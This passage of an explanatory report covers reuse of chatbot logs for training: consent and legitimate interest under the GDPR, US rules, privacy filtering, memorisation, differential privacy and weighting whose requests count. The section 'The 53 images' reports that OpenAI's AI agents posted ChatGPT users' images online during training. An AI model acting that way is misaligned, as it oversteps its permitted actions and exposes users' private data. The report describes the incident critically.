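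GitHub defends the change as established industry practice and as a way to improve the product. GitHub had already trained on data from Microsoft's employees, and programmers then accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages. It expects data from a wider group to help with a wider range of work. That is plausible, since Microsoft's programmers are an unusual sample, but it explains why GitHub wants the data without showing that users agreed to supply it.

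### Consent and legitimate interest in Europe

Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, a company needs a legal basis to process personal data. The two most relevant to chat logs are consent and legitimate interest, and an opt-out default is judged very differently under each.

EU law requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and expressed through a clear action. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked doesn't count. The Decoder relied on this rule when it argued that Anthropic's window didn't meet European standards.

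Legitimate interest doesn't require the user's agreement. The company must pass three steps:

1. It has a lawful, clearly stated interest in using the data.
2. It needs the data for that purpose and can't reasonably achieve the same result in a less intrusive way.
3. The user's interests and rights don't outweigh the company's interest.

Users can object to the processing, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds not to. Every company in King and colleagues' study that mentioned the GDPR claimed legitimate interest. Wheeler reports that Anthropic cites an interest in ensuring that AI "has a positive impact on society". Because Anthropic doesn't rely on consent alone, the rule on pre-ticked boxes doesn't settle whether its training is lawful.

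In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, issued an opinion on personal data in AI models. It accepted that legitimate interest can justify training a model, and gave a chatbot that assists users as a possible example. Regulators must still judge each case, partly by what users could reasonably expect. The Board warned that mentioning training in a privacy policy isn't enough by itself to create that expectation. Safeguards such as an easy opt-out count in the company's favour.

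So an opt-out that doesn't count as consent can still help a company that relies on legitimate interest. How the company presents the opt-out matters under both tests, because users are unlikely to expect a use of their data that they had little chance to notice.

The second step could also make it easier to justify reusing some kinds of log than others. Generated prompts seem to be a better substitute for real ones in mathematics than in editing, so a developer has a weaker claim to need its users' maths homework than the emails they want edited. No regulator seems to have ruled on this argument.

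The GDPR gives stricter protection to data about health, religion, sexual orientation and some other subjects. A company can't rely on legitimate interest alone to use such data, and usually needs explicit consent or another specific exception. People often discuss these subjects with chatbots, but the Board didn't examine these rules in detail in its opinion.

### Italy's case against OpenAI

Italy came closest to answering whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training on personal data. Its data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily restricted ChatGPT's use of Italians' data in March 2023, ten days after a data breach. In November 2024 it decided to fine OpenAI €15 million. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports the Garante's finding that OpenAI had used personal data to train ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis". The Garante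 also objected to OpenAI's privacy notice, its lack of age checks and its failure to report the breach, and ordered a six-month public information campaign.

The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The court never decided whether the training was lawful. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that it considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, which concerned jurisdiction. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) is therefore misleading when it describes the judgment as overturning the substance of the decision.

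Under the GDPR, a company with a main office in the EU answers chiefly to that country's regulator. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary during the investigation, and the Irish regulator recognised it in February 2024, nine months before the Italian decision. The Garante argued that it could still punish earlier breaches, but the court held that the case should have gone to Ireland. ADVANT Nctm, a law firm, expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations, so the central question about training remains open.

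### Changed terms in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has used this power to enforce privacy promises. In 2004 it settled a case against Gateway Learning, an education company that had loosened its privacy policy and applied the new version to data collected under the old one. In February 2024 the FTC warned AI companies that quietly changing their terms to permit training on customers' data could also be unfair or deceptive.

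The warning concerned hidden or retroactive changes, not opt-out defaults in general, and it wasn't a court ruling. Anthropic and GitHub both announced their changes and gave users about a month to respond, so they avoided the clearest violations. An old Claude chat that a user resumes is a harder case, because Anthropic collected the earlier messages under stricter terms. Anthropic could reply that it disclosed that it would reuse these chats, and that the user accepted the new terms before the reuse began.

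King and colleagues describe three cases in which the FTC penalized companies by making them delete algorithms as well as the personal data used to build them. By the time of their study, the FTC had taken no such privacy action against a large developer of language models.

State laws add some rights. Californians can ask a company what data it holds about them, have that data deleted, and limit the use of sensitive information. But California's law doesn't generally prohibit companies from collecting personal data. King and colleagues recommend that lawmakers require an opt-in before companies train on chats.

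### People who never saw the setting

Chats often contain information about people other than the user who accepted the terms. When the office worker pastes a supplier's email, the log may contain the supplier's name, phone number and explanation that a relative's illness delayed the order. The supplier has no account, and so no setting for opting out of training. Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024) acknowledges that the company may "incidentally" process the personal data of people who don't use its services, and describes rights they may have over it. To use those rights, the supplier would first have to learn that the office worker had pasted the email. Filters may remove the phone number before training, but the supplier still hasn't agreed to the log's reuse.

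Children can press "Accept" without being able to give legally valid consent. The GDPR sets the age for consenting to online services at 16, which member states can lower to 13. OpenAI now lets parents or guardians who have linked a teenager's account to their own decide whether to allow training on the teenager's chats, but this doesn't help teenagers whose parents don't know about the account.

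Employers also have an interest, since the email may contain the company's prices and the code may belong to the company. An employee using a personal account can agree for themselves but often has no authority to share such material. In response to GitHub's change, Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* (2026) barred staff from using personal plans on university code unless they turned training off and got written approval in advance.

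An employer can keep its requests out of training by paying for a business account. OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub all exclude business customers' data by default or by contract, whereas consumers have to opt out. Heise's *Only with opt-out* (2026) adds that GitHub exempted students and teachers who get the Pro plan free. Each exemption removes a whole group's requests from the logs, which shifts the mix towards individual users.

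At OpenAI, the default exemption now covers API customers, the group whose requests it used to train InstructGPT.

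## What happens to private information in reused logs?

Several people and programs can read a log as it moves from a company's storage to a training set. Suppose the office worker had left training switched on when pasting in the supplier's email, which contains a name, a phone number and a mention of a relative's illness. The table shows what happens to that email at each step OpenAI describes for ChatGPT. Other developers may order the steps differently or skip some.

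| Stage | What the developer does | Who or what can read the email |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Keeps the conversation with the user's account | Software that looks for misuse and, in some cases, trained reviewers |
| Separation | Detaches the conversation from the account | Software |
| Filtering | Masks names, phone numbers and similar details | The filter, which needs the original text |
| Judging | Collects comparisons or written responses | Labelers, or a model that replaces them |
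| Training | Trains the assistant on the prompt | The model in training |
| Release | Lets the public use the assistant | Anyone to whom the model repeats the text |

Some of this access is unrelated to training, so opting out presumably doesn't prevent it. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* lets the company monitor any content to prevent misuse. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) mentions trained reviewers who help detect signs of serious self-harm in teenagers' chats.

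Separation removes the office worker's account details but leaves the email unchanged, including the supplier's name at the start. Filtering is meant to remove identifying information from the text itself. In May 2025, King and colleagues found this step only in Microsoft's policies, but in a leaflet dated that August, OpenAI (2025) also described filtering ChatGPT conversations this way before training.

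Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* that labelers are the people most likely to read a customer's prompt. For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked labelers to remove personal details from the prompts, so the labelers had to read those details first. An automatic filter avoids some of this exposure if it runs before labelers see the prompts. In reinforcement learning, nobody needs to read the prompt.

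### How much personal information chats contain

Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, ran a commercial detector of personal information on English conversations from WildChat. The detector flagged over 70% of users' queries, even though WildChat's creators had already removed some personal details. It flagged 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. People paste whole letters and files into these requests without removing the names, even though the tasks don't feel like confiding in anyone.

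The 70% figure overstates how much of this was private. The detector flagged names in stories, which are common in WildChat and often fictional, and wrongly labeled pieces of code as web addresses. But it also missed sensitive subjects that such detectors aren't built to catch, such as drug use or sexual preferences, which a separate check with GPT-4 found in almost 15% of conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that WildChat's creators scrubbed the data further after the researchers shared these findings with them.

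Some WildChat users may have chosen the service to hide what they were doing, so later studies asked people to donate their ordinary ChatGPT histories. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) collected histories from 300 people in the United States and Europe and found personal data in 35% of conversations and 22% of turns. The rate was over 50% for job searches and for drafting emails. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Both studies used a language model to classify the data. The one in *Bowling with ChatGPT* was right 79% of the time when checked against human judgments, so the percentages are approximate.

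People seldom state who they are. Of the flagged messages in Zaman and Garimella's data, only 1.5% gave an age, while a quarter revealed something about work or education and 12% something about mood or personality.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) looked for health information in 179,057 ChatGPT conversations and rated 3.62% of them, or about 6,500, as highly sensitive. These conversations contained details such as clinical histories, stigmatised conditions and the names of hospitals.

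### Whether a tuned model can repeat its prompts

To find out whether a model repeats its fine-tuning data, researchers need to know what that data was. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) therefore studied models whose training sets are public, including OLMo 2, an earlier model from Ai2, and Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning.

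OLMo 2 generated many texts that closely resembled its supervised fine-tuning examples. Open-Reasoner-Zero reproduced some of its training questions word for word, which surprised the researchers because reinforcement learning rewards responses and doesn't directly teach a model to predict prompts. Models were more likely to reproduce examples that appeared in several versions in the training data. The study also answers whether the requests a tuned model generates resemble those it was trained on, which Magpie had left open.

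Most of these matches were in meaning rather than wording. For example, a multiple-choice maths question counted as a match even if some of the answer options had changed. When Barbero and colleagues counted only nearly identical text, OLMo 2's rate was negligible. A paraphrase is almost as useful as the original to a competitor copying a training set, and models trained on the recovered data did about as well as the original models on most tests. But a person whose email was in the training data loses little privacy if a model produces a similar email with a different phone number. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a model can reveal its mix of prompts than that it will reveal a particular person's secrets. It also covers only open models, and its approach doesn't carry over directly to products such as ChatGPT.

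Other work suggests that the risk depends on the fine-tuning method. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how easily an outsider could tell whether a given text was in the fine-tuning set. When fine-tuning changed the model's parameters, larger models memorised more than smaller ones. Methods that left the parameters unchanged and learned a small addition to the prompt led to little memorisation at any model size.

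Later training can also make a model more likely to reveal something it memorised earlier. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) tested three models that, before fine-tuning, had memorised some email addresses from the archive of Enron, a US company. Reinforcement learning on harmless facts that contained no personal data made the addresses easier to recover. The models' reasoning and their tendency to refuse requests hardly changed, so the usual checks before a release wouldn't have revealed the problem. Nobody has shown the same for customers' chats from an earlier round of fine-tuning, but the result is a reason to test for leaks after the last round as well. It also makes OpenAI's practice of training its models to refuse requests for private information less reassuring.

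### Masking personal details with Privacy Filter

On 22 April 2026, OpenAI released a version of its filter for anyone to use, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. Privacy Filter is a small language model that marks personal details in a text so that software can replace them with labels. It covers eight categories: names of private individuals, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It can run on the user's machine. Because it uses context, it can mask a private person's address and leave an official business address alone.

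OpenAI reports that on a public benchmark the filter found 98.04% of the personal details, and that 94.04% of what it masked was personal. The F1 score, the usual way of combining these two figures, was 96%, rising to 97.43% after OpenAI corrected mistakes in the benchmark.

If an email contains ten personal details and the filter has a 98% chance of catching each one, there is an 18% chance that it misses at least one. The filter's accuracy depends on the kind of text. In one specialised field, its F1 score was only 54% until OpenAI trained it on some examples from that field, which raised the score to 96%. OpenAI warns that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and that its performance may vary with language and naming conventions.

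In the supplier's email, the filter should mask the name and phone number. It would leave in the relative's illness, because none of the eight categories covers health, religion, politics or sexuality. OpenAI's own version has had further training and may cover more. Anyone who knows which supplier delivered late that month, and why, could still recognise the sender. OpenAI says Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization tool".

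Zaman and Garimella tested a different kind of cleaning. They removed every message in which a user stated an age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked Llama 3.3 70B to guess facts about each user from the remaining messages. The table compares the model's F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, with the scores from always guessing the most common answer.

| Fact | Llama 3.3 70B | Most common answer |
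|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

Some of the clues were obvious, such as Brazilians writing in Portuguese. It is unclear from the paper whether place names stayed in the text, which would have made the country much easier to guess. Other guesses followed stereotypes. The model mistook 165 of the 360 women for men, often because they had asked technical questions, and it placed nobody over 45 in the right age bracket. Country and gender are far from enough to identify someone, but each fact narrows the possibilities, and a few unusual ones together can single out a person.

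### The 53 images

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had posted images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. It had found 53 cases. The links were unlisted, so a stranger would have needed the exact address to see an image. OpenAI called this "not an appropriate use of this data" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says its rogue agents posted 53 ChatGPT users’ images online*). It had worked with the hosting companies to take down most of the images and was still trying to remove the rest.

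The images came from accounts whose settings allowed training. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) says these users had agreed to it. Mills's *OpenAI agents posted user images online, company discloses new security incidents* (2026) says, more precisely, that they hadn't opted out.

OpenAI said it had put the images through its usual two steps, first removing account details and then using a version of Privacy Filter to strip out names, contact details and account numbers. But the released filter works only on text, and a text-only filter wouldn't hide a face or the front of a house. OpenAI wouldn't say whether the images showed real people. Constantin reports that three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anonymised data may still contain personal details.

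OpenAI also said that it couldn't link the images back to user accounts. If so, it presumably couldn't warn the people who had uploaded them, and it isn't clear whether the 53 cases involved 53 people or fewer. Separating data from accounts makes it harder for anyone who sees the training data to identify the owner, but it also makes it harder for the company to identify the owner after a leak.

The case also shows that information in a log can reach outsiders during training. A model that only writes responses can reveal a prompt by memorising it and repeating it after release, but an agent with internet access can pass on a user's file during training or testing, even if it hasn't memorised anything. OpenAI says the leaks happened before it added safeguards in response to an earlier security breach.

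### Differential privacy

Filters look for details that someone thought to list in advance. Differential privacy instead limits how much any single record can affect the result, whatever the record contains. A training procedure $M$ has this property if, for any two sets of prompts $A$ and $A'$ that differ by one prompt, and for any set of outcomes $S$,

$$\Pr[M(A)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(A')\in S]+\delta$$

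The parameter $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If it were zero, and ignoring $\delta$, adding or removing the office worker's prompt would not change the chance of any outcome. As epsilon grows, the prompt can have more influence. The second parameter, $\delta$, is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails.

Suppose a model trained without the supplier's email has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the supplier's phone number. With an epsilon of 2.91, training on the email could raise that chance to at most about 18 in 10,000. With an epsilon of 5.98, the limit is about 395 in 10,000, or 4%. These are worst cases, and real leaks are usually much rarer. However, in this form the guarantee covers a single prompt, so a user who mentions the same detail in fifty prompts has much weaker protection.

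Developers get the guarantee by capping each prompt's influence on every training update and adding random noise. Yu, Kairouz and colleagues could have trained an assistant this way directly, but labelers would still have read the real prompts. They used differential privacy to make substitutes instead:

1. They fine-tuned a model, with differential privacy, on 180,000 real prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and had it write a million synthetic ones.
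2. A program sorted the synthetic prompts into 1,000 clusters of similar requests and counted how many real prompts were closest to each cluster.
3. They added random noise to the counts and then selected synthetic prompts in the resulting proportions.

Labelers could then work on the synthetic prompts without seeing real ones. In the experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the responses, and the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on each set. GPT-4 compared these models' answers with those of a model trained on prompts from FLAN, Google's academic collection.

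| Training prompts | Epsilon | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real prompts | No guarantee | 68.9% |
| Synthetic, matched to the noisy counts | 5.98 | 67.8% |
| Synthetic, matched to the noisy counts | 2.91 | 65.6% |
| Synthetic, not matched | 5.94 | 62.7% |
| Real prompts, with private training of the assistant | 5.94 | 60.7% |

Replacing real prompts with synthetic ones lowered results by a small amount, 1.1 percentage points at the weaker setting and 3.3 at the stronger one. The matching step accounts for much of this success. Yu, Kairouz and colleagues also found that the synthetic prompts worked about as well as real ones in a test with reinforcement learning.

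### Whose requests privacy protection removes

Masking a name keeps the request, so it should have little effect on the mix of prompts. Discarding every conversation that contains personal information would change the mix a lot. At the rates Mireshghallah and colleagues found, a developer who started with 100 translation requests and 100 code-editing requests would keep 52 of the translation requests and 84 of the code-editing requests. Translation would fall from half of these prompts to 38%. The developer would also lose many requests to draft emails, because Karnam and colleagues often found personal data in them.

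A developer might discard only the chats on sensitive subjects, but many people need help with those. In a survey for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 47% of respondents had used ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, 26.7% for mental health support and 12.7% for legal guidance. If training included none of these requests, the assistant would have to answer them from what it had learned on other subjects.

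Differential privacy suppresses rare requests rather than sensitive ones. If thousands of people ask about depression, their requests can still shape the synthetic prompts, because the guarantee limits the influence of each prompt, not the subject as a whole. But if only one user asks how to explain a rare disease to an employer, the guarantee protects that user by keeping the synthetic prompts much the same as if they had never asked.

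The noise in the counts also matters more for small groups. In Yu, Kairouz and colleagues' experiment, the average cluster had 180 real prompts and the noise had a standard deviation of 10, which hardly changes a count that large. A cluster with five real prompts would get a count of zero or less about 31% of the time, and at other times a count several times too high. In practice, the clusters with the fewest real prompts had no coherent subject, so this step may have removed more nonsense than minority interests.

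The idea that privacy protection shifts an assistant towards common and less sensitive needs is inferred from how these methods work and is not a measured result. Yu, Kairouz and colleagues report win rates averaged over 800 test prompts, with no breakdown by kind of user. The 1.1 points lost at the weaker setting could be the same loss for everyone, or a loss of 55 points on 2% of the prompts and nothing on the rest.

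## Whose requests should count, and how could a developer weight them?

Heavy use, opt-outs and privacy filters change the mix of prompts without anyone choosing the result. A developer who wants to choose that mix must first decide what to count.

Suppose 100 people use an assistant for a month. Seventy-two of them send one prompt each asking it to shorten an email, and 18 send one prompt each about an eviction notice. The other ten are programmers who send 50 coding requests each, so the log has 590 prompts. The table shows the share of training each kind of request would get under different rules.

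| Rule | Coding (10 users) | Emails (72 users) | Notices to leave (18 users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt counts equally | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| Every prompt counts, up to five per user | 36% | 51% | 13% |
| Every user counts equally | 10% | 72% | 18% |
| Prompts count by stakes, with each notice worth ten other prompts | 66% | 10% | 24% |
| Every kind of request counts equally | 33% | 33% | 33% |

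### Four ways to count

Counting every prompt equally matches training to the work that people bring to the assistant. If every answer is worth about the same to the person who gets it, improving the average answer does the most good in total. Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) say in *Aya Model*, a paper on an assistant for 101 languages, that a key principle of machine learning is that training data should mirror the real-world distribution. But they use the principle to criticise existing fine-tuning datasets, 73% of which are mainly in English, so what it recommends depends on which real-world distribution one means. In a log, someone who sent one prompt and gave up after a bad answer has a fiftieth of the influence of a programmer who sent fifty, and may need the improvement more.

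Counting every user equally follows the principle of one person, one vote. Using a product more often doesn't make someone's needs more important, and a model probably learns less from a programmer's fiftieth request than from another user's first. But this rule gives someone who tried the assistant once out of curiosity the same weight as someone who depends on it for a living. A cap on requests per user is a compromise, and OpenAI used one for InstructGPT, but the number is arbitrary. With a cap of ten instead of five, the programmers would supply 53% of the prompts.

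The rule also conflicts with privacy. Once a developer has detached conversations from accounts, it can't tell whether 50 prompts came from one person or from 50, unless it counted each person's prompts beforehand.

A developer could weight requests by their stakes. A clumsy email may waste a minute of its sender's time, while a tenant who misunderstands a notice may miss the deadline for contesting it. But somebody has to decide how much more the notice should count. If each notice were worth 50 other prompts instead of ten, notices would take up 61% of the training. The stakes may also be unclear from the prompt, since "shorten this email" could concern lunch or the last chance to save a contract. And extra weight does little good if the model already answers the important requests well.

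The mathematics and experiments best support covering every kind of request. They suggest that a kind's exact share may matter much less than whether it occurs at all. But the result depends on how the developer defines the categories. If all categories had equal weight, splitting coding into Python and JavaScript would raise coding's share from a third to a half without any change in people's requests.

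Covering a category may also achieve little if its prompts are too alike. Üstün and colleagues extended the training data of an older model, mT0, from 46 languages to 101, and its average score on unfamiliar tasks fell from 72.9% to 65.8%. More than half of the extended data came from a handful of datasets, including European Union laws and a translation test. The researchers attribute the drop more to this narrow data than to the number of languages, because their own model, trained on more varied data in the same 101 languages, scored 73.9%.

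A developer can combine these rules. It could guarantee each kind of request 10% of the training and divide the remaining 70% equally among users, which would give coding 17%, emails 60% and notices 23%. Setting a minimum first is sensible, given the evidence for coverage. How to divide the rest is mostly a moral question that benchmarks can't settle.

### Turning a target into weights

Let $w_g$ be a group's share of the log, as before, and $t_g$ the share that the developer wants. Each prompt in the group then gets the weight

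$$m_g=\frac{t_g}{w_g}$$

Suppose coding prompts make up 40% of a log and the target is 10%. Each coding prompt gets a weight of 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, and every other prompt gets 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5. The developer can apply the weights by drawing prompts more or less often, or by scaling each prompt's effect on the model's parameters.

Weighting has a cost, because the training now relies more heavily on some prompts than on others. Survey statisticians measure this cost with the effective sample size, where $m_i$ is the weight of prompt $i$:

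$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i m_i\right)^2}{\sum_i m_i^2}$$

For a log of 1,000 prompts, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 400 × 0.0625 + 600 × 2.25 = 1,375. The effective sample size is 1,000² / 1,375, or about 727 prompts, 73% of the log. An average over the weighted log is roughly as precise as one over 727 equally weighted prompts. If the developer instead discarded coding prompts until they made up 10%, 667 prompts would remain, so weighting preserves slightly more precision. The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide to how well a model learns.

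The effective sample shrinks more when the group being upweighted is rare. If emails with a legal deadline make up 0.5% of the log and the developer wants 10%, each gets a weight of 20, and the effective sample falls to 36% of the log's size. In a log of 1,000 prompts, five emails would then account for a tenth of the training, and the model might learn the peculiarities of those five.

Üstün and colleagues tested something similar with the prompts and responses that volunteers had written for the Aya project. They had 199,500 of these examples and trained on 25 million in total, counting repeats, so giving the volunteers' work a 25% share meant repeating each example more than 30 times. They compared this mixture with one that gave more weight to existing datasets that people had turned into requests with templates, and another that gave more weight to machine translations.

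| Mixture | Volunteers' share | Unfamiliar tasks | Translation into English | Summaries | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More from volunteers | 25% | 73.9 | 25.1 | 22.2 | 77.9 |
| More templates | 20% | 75.1 | 25.0 | 23.2 | 78.8 |
| More translations | 10% | 73.9 | 29.1 | 22.0 | 77.8 |

Üstün and colleagues report that the first mixture commonly had the lowest average performance, and suspect that the repetition led to overfitting, where a model learns particular examples instead of a general skill. The scores here are weak evidence for that, because the second mixture repeated the volunteers' examples about 25 times and did best in three of the four columns. The mixtures also differed in their other ingredients, and the paper compares only the second and third on open-ended requests written by volunteers, so it doesn't show whether the extra weight helped people who ask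 for the same sort of thing as the volunteers.

### What weights can't repair

If a group sent no prompts, its share of the log is zero and the formula is undefined. A developer can't use weights to learn what people would have asked if the product had supported their language.

Giving a large weight to a group that sent very few prompts makes a few individuals its representatives. In *Aya Dataset*, Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) report that one volunteer contributed all the Zulu examples and another all the Sindhi ones. Giving Zulu ten times the weight would make one person's interests ten times as influential without adding anything from other Zulu speakers.

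Weighting categories also doesn't change the differences within each one. Balancing public datasets by topic and task, for example, removed little of what distinguished them. Grouping people by nationality has the same weakness. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) proposes a way to weight preferences from minority countries, but warns that treating a country as one group can hide the views of minorities inside it.

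### Asking people whom the logs miss

Developers can remedy missing requests by collecting them. Aya is the broadest attempt, with 2,997 registered contributors in 119 countries. They could write a new prompt and response, improve an existing pair, or rate other people's work. Contributors first signed in through Discord, a chat service, but the organisers added a second option after finding that people in some countries rarely used it. Nearly half of the users visited on a phone.

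Aya covers 65 languages, 31 of which have few digital resources. But volunteers chose how much to write, so some wrote far more than others. Malagasy, the main language of Madagascar, has 14,597 examples, the most of any language, while Kurdish has 79. In 12 languages, five or fewer people wrote all the examples. About 68% of the registered users were men, and more than two-thirds were between 18 and 35.

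Human judges in seven languages preferred the assistant trained partly on this data to mT0 and its extended version in 77% of comparisons on average. Most of this advantage may have come from other data, however. Aya's volunteers supplied 10% of the examples in the final mixture, while 22.5% came from English prompts by ShareGPT users, which Üstün and colleagues had machine-translated into 93 languages. Adding the volunteers' work improved open-ended answers, but an assistant built for underserved languages still learned more from translated ChatGPT requests than from requests written by speakers of those languages.

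Meta paid 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to make the 233,319 comparisons in Community Alignment, a dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Participants began some conversations with a set prompt and others with their own, and wrote every later prompt themselves. The typical participant held 26 conversations. A subset of 2,215 people is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country.

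Zhang and colleagues report a large training effect, which they produced by varying only the responses a judge could choose from. The prompts came from the earlier PRISM collection, not from the new requests. Ordinary responses were so alike that fine-tuning could hardly move a model towards, say, more traditional or more secular values. When they asked one model for four responses reflecting diverse values, the fine-tuned models beat the originals in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o, rather than the participants, chose the preferred responses. The experiment is good evidence that collecting requests from more people isn't enough if all the available responses express the same outlook.

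*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) is the French government's report on its own free website, where visitors type any request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. By February 2026 the site had collected more than 600,000 prompts, 89% of them in French, compared with 1.5% in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Science and education account for 32% of the topics, probably because of heavy use by schools and universities. Termignon and colleagues expected over 1.5 million students to use the site in 2026 through a national digital skills programme, which could increase that skew. Visitors don't need an account, so the site attracts people who would not register, but its organisers can't cap heavy users or weight requests by age. The paper reports no test of whether training on the prompts improves an assistant.

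All three projects miss people who would never type to a chatbot. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reaches them indirectly, through surveys of values that interviewers conducted face to face with nationally representative samples. It used 100 respondents from each of 20 countries. Language models turned each person's answers into dilemmas, each with one response that fits the person's values and one that doesn't, producing about 500,000 examples.

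Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model separately for five countries and compared each version's values with that country's scores in a different survey. Fine-tuning reduced the average error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Human evaluators in India and Japan chose the fine-tuned model's answer as more typical of their country about 71% of the time. In Brazil the figure was 58%, which could have been chance. Training on Community Alignment instead brought moderate gains for India and none for Brazil.

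With equal amounts of data for India, examples based on PersonaHub's descriptions reduced the error by 7.0% and those based on the survey by 18.1%, so the survey answers evidently contain something that invented personas lack. But the survey asked people about family, work and religion, not about what they wanted from an assistant. Their answers can help a model give a Zimbabwean user advice that fits local values, but they don't show whether that user would rather have help with a school form or a supplier's invoice. A model still made up the requests, in English. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that synthetic data of this kind moves decisions from the people who contribute data to whoever instructs the model.

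Recruiting a balanced group is feasible on a much larger scale. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States, across 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity, politics and country, to evaluate models. A developer could recruit people the same way and instead ask what they last needed help with.

### Who should decide the mix

Coyne writes about labelers, but parts of the argument also apply to prompts. Coyne recommends a group that matches a community's proportions when the goal is to learn what the community thinks. For finding ways an assistant might harm people, a wide range of people matters more than exact proportions. By the same reasoning, a developer could count people equally when choosing everyday requests and draw on a wide range of people when choosing safety prompts.

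If the developer decides, at least it is clear who is responsible. Coyne also thinks companies have a fair claim to decide things like an assistant's tone, since it is their product. It is harder to leave the mix of prompts to them, because a company has a commercial reason to favour the customers who pay most, and the people who lose out may never find out why their answers are worse.

Customers know what they need, and a survey with one response per customer would stop heavy users from dominating the results. It would still leave out people who tried the product and left, and those who never had access to it.

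A panel drawn from the public could include them. Coyne compares such a panel to a "mini-legislature", whose authority depends on whether it is representative and whether the developer agrees to follow its decisions. OpenAI has consulted the public without going that far. It recruited about 1,000 English readers living in 19 countries to review how its models should behave on value-sensitive subjects, then adopted some of the resulting changes to its Model Spec and set others aside for practical reasons. That exercise concerned the written specification, but a company could run a similar one on whose requests to train on. Coyne warns against presenting a decision as the public's when the company has kept control of it, because that makes the company look less responsible for the decision than it is.

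A panel would also need to know what is in the logs, which companies keep private. Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, suggests that AI agents could deliberate on people's behalf about choices that depend on such information. In a study with 746 people, most preferred to take part themselves, but the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between giving their views to a single AI model and participating directly. However, agents had more influence if their instructions made them wordier or less cooperative. A panel of agents could therefore give some people more influence than others, as happens with heavy users.

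A public panel could reasonably set broad minimums, such as a share for each major language or for requests about housing and health. The developer would decide how to meet them and be accountable for the result. The panel would need only a summary of what the logs contain and lack, so it wouldn't have to read anyone's chats.

### Publishing the targets

A developer could publish its target shares for the mix of prompts alongside its written specification. OpenAI argues that a public Model Spec gives people "something concrete to examine, question, and improve", and the same argument applies to the mix. A tenants' organisation can't object to the weight given to housing questions if that weight is secret. Ai2 already publishes the shares it used for Olmo 3, but doesn't say whom they are supposed to represent, so readers can't tell whether they were chosen deliberately.

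Target shares would be easy to misread on their own, since response length and repetition also affect a prompt's influence. In a useful statement, the developer would name the population the mix is meant to serve, state whether it counted prompts or people, and list the groups it knows are missing. It would also give the share achieved for each target, in broad bands if necessary to protect trade secrets, and test results for each group. If a developer aimed for 10% coding and ended up with 40%, outsiders could then ask why, and whether people who wanted help with emails got worse answers as a result.
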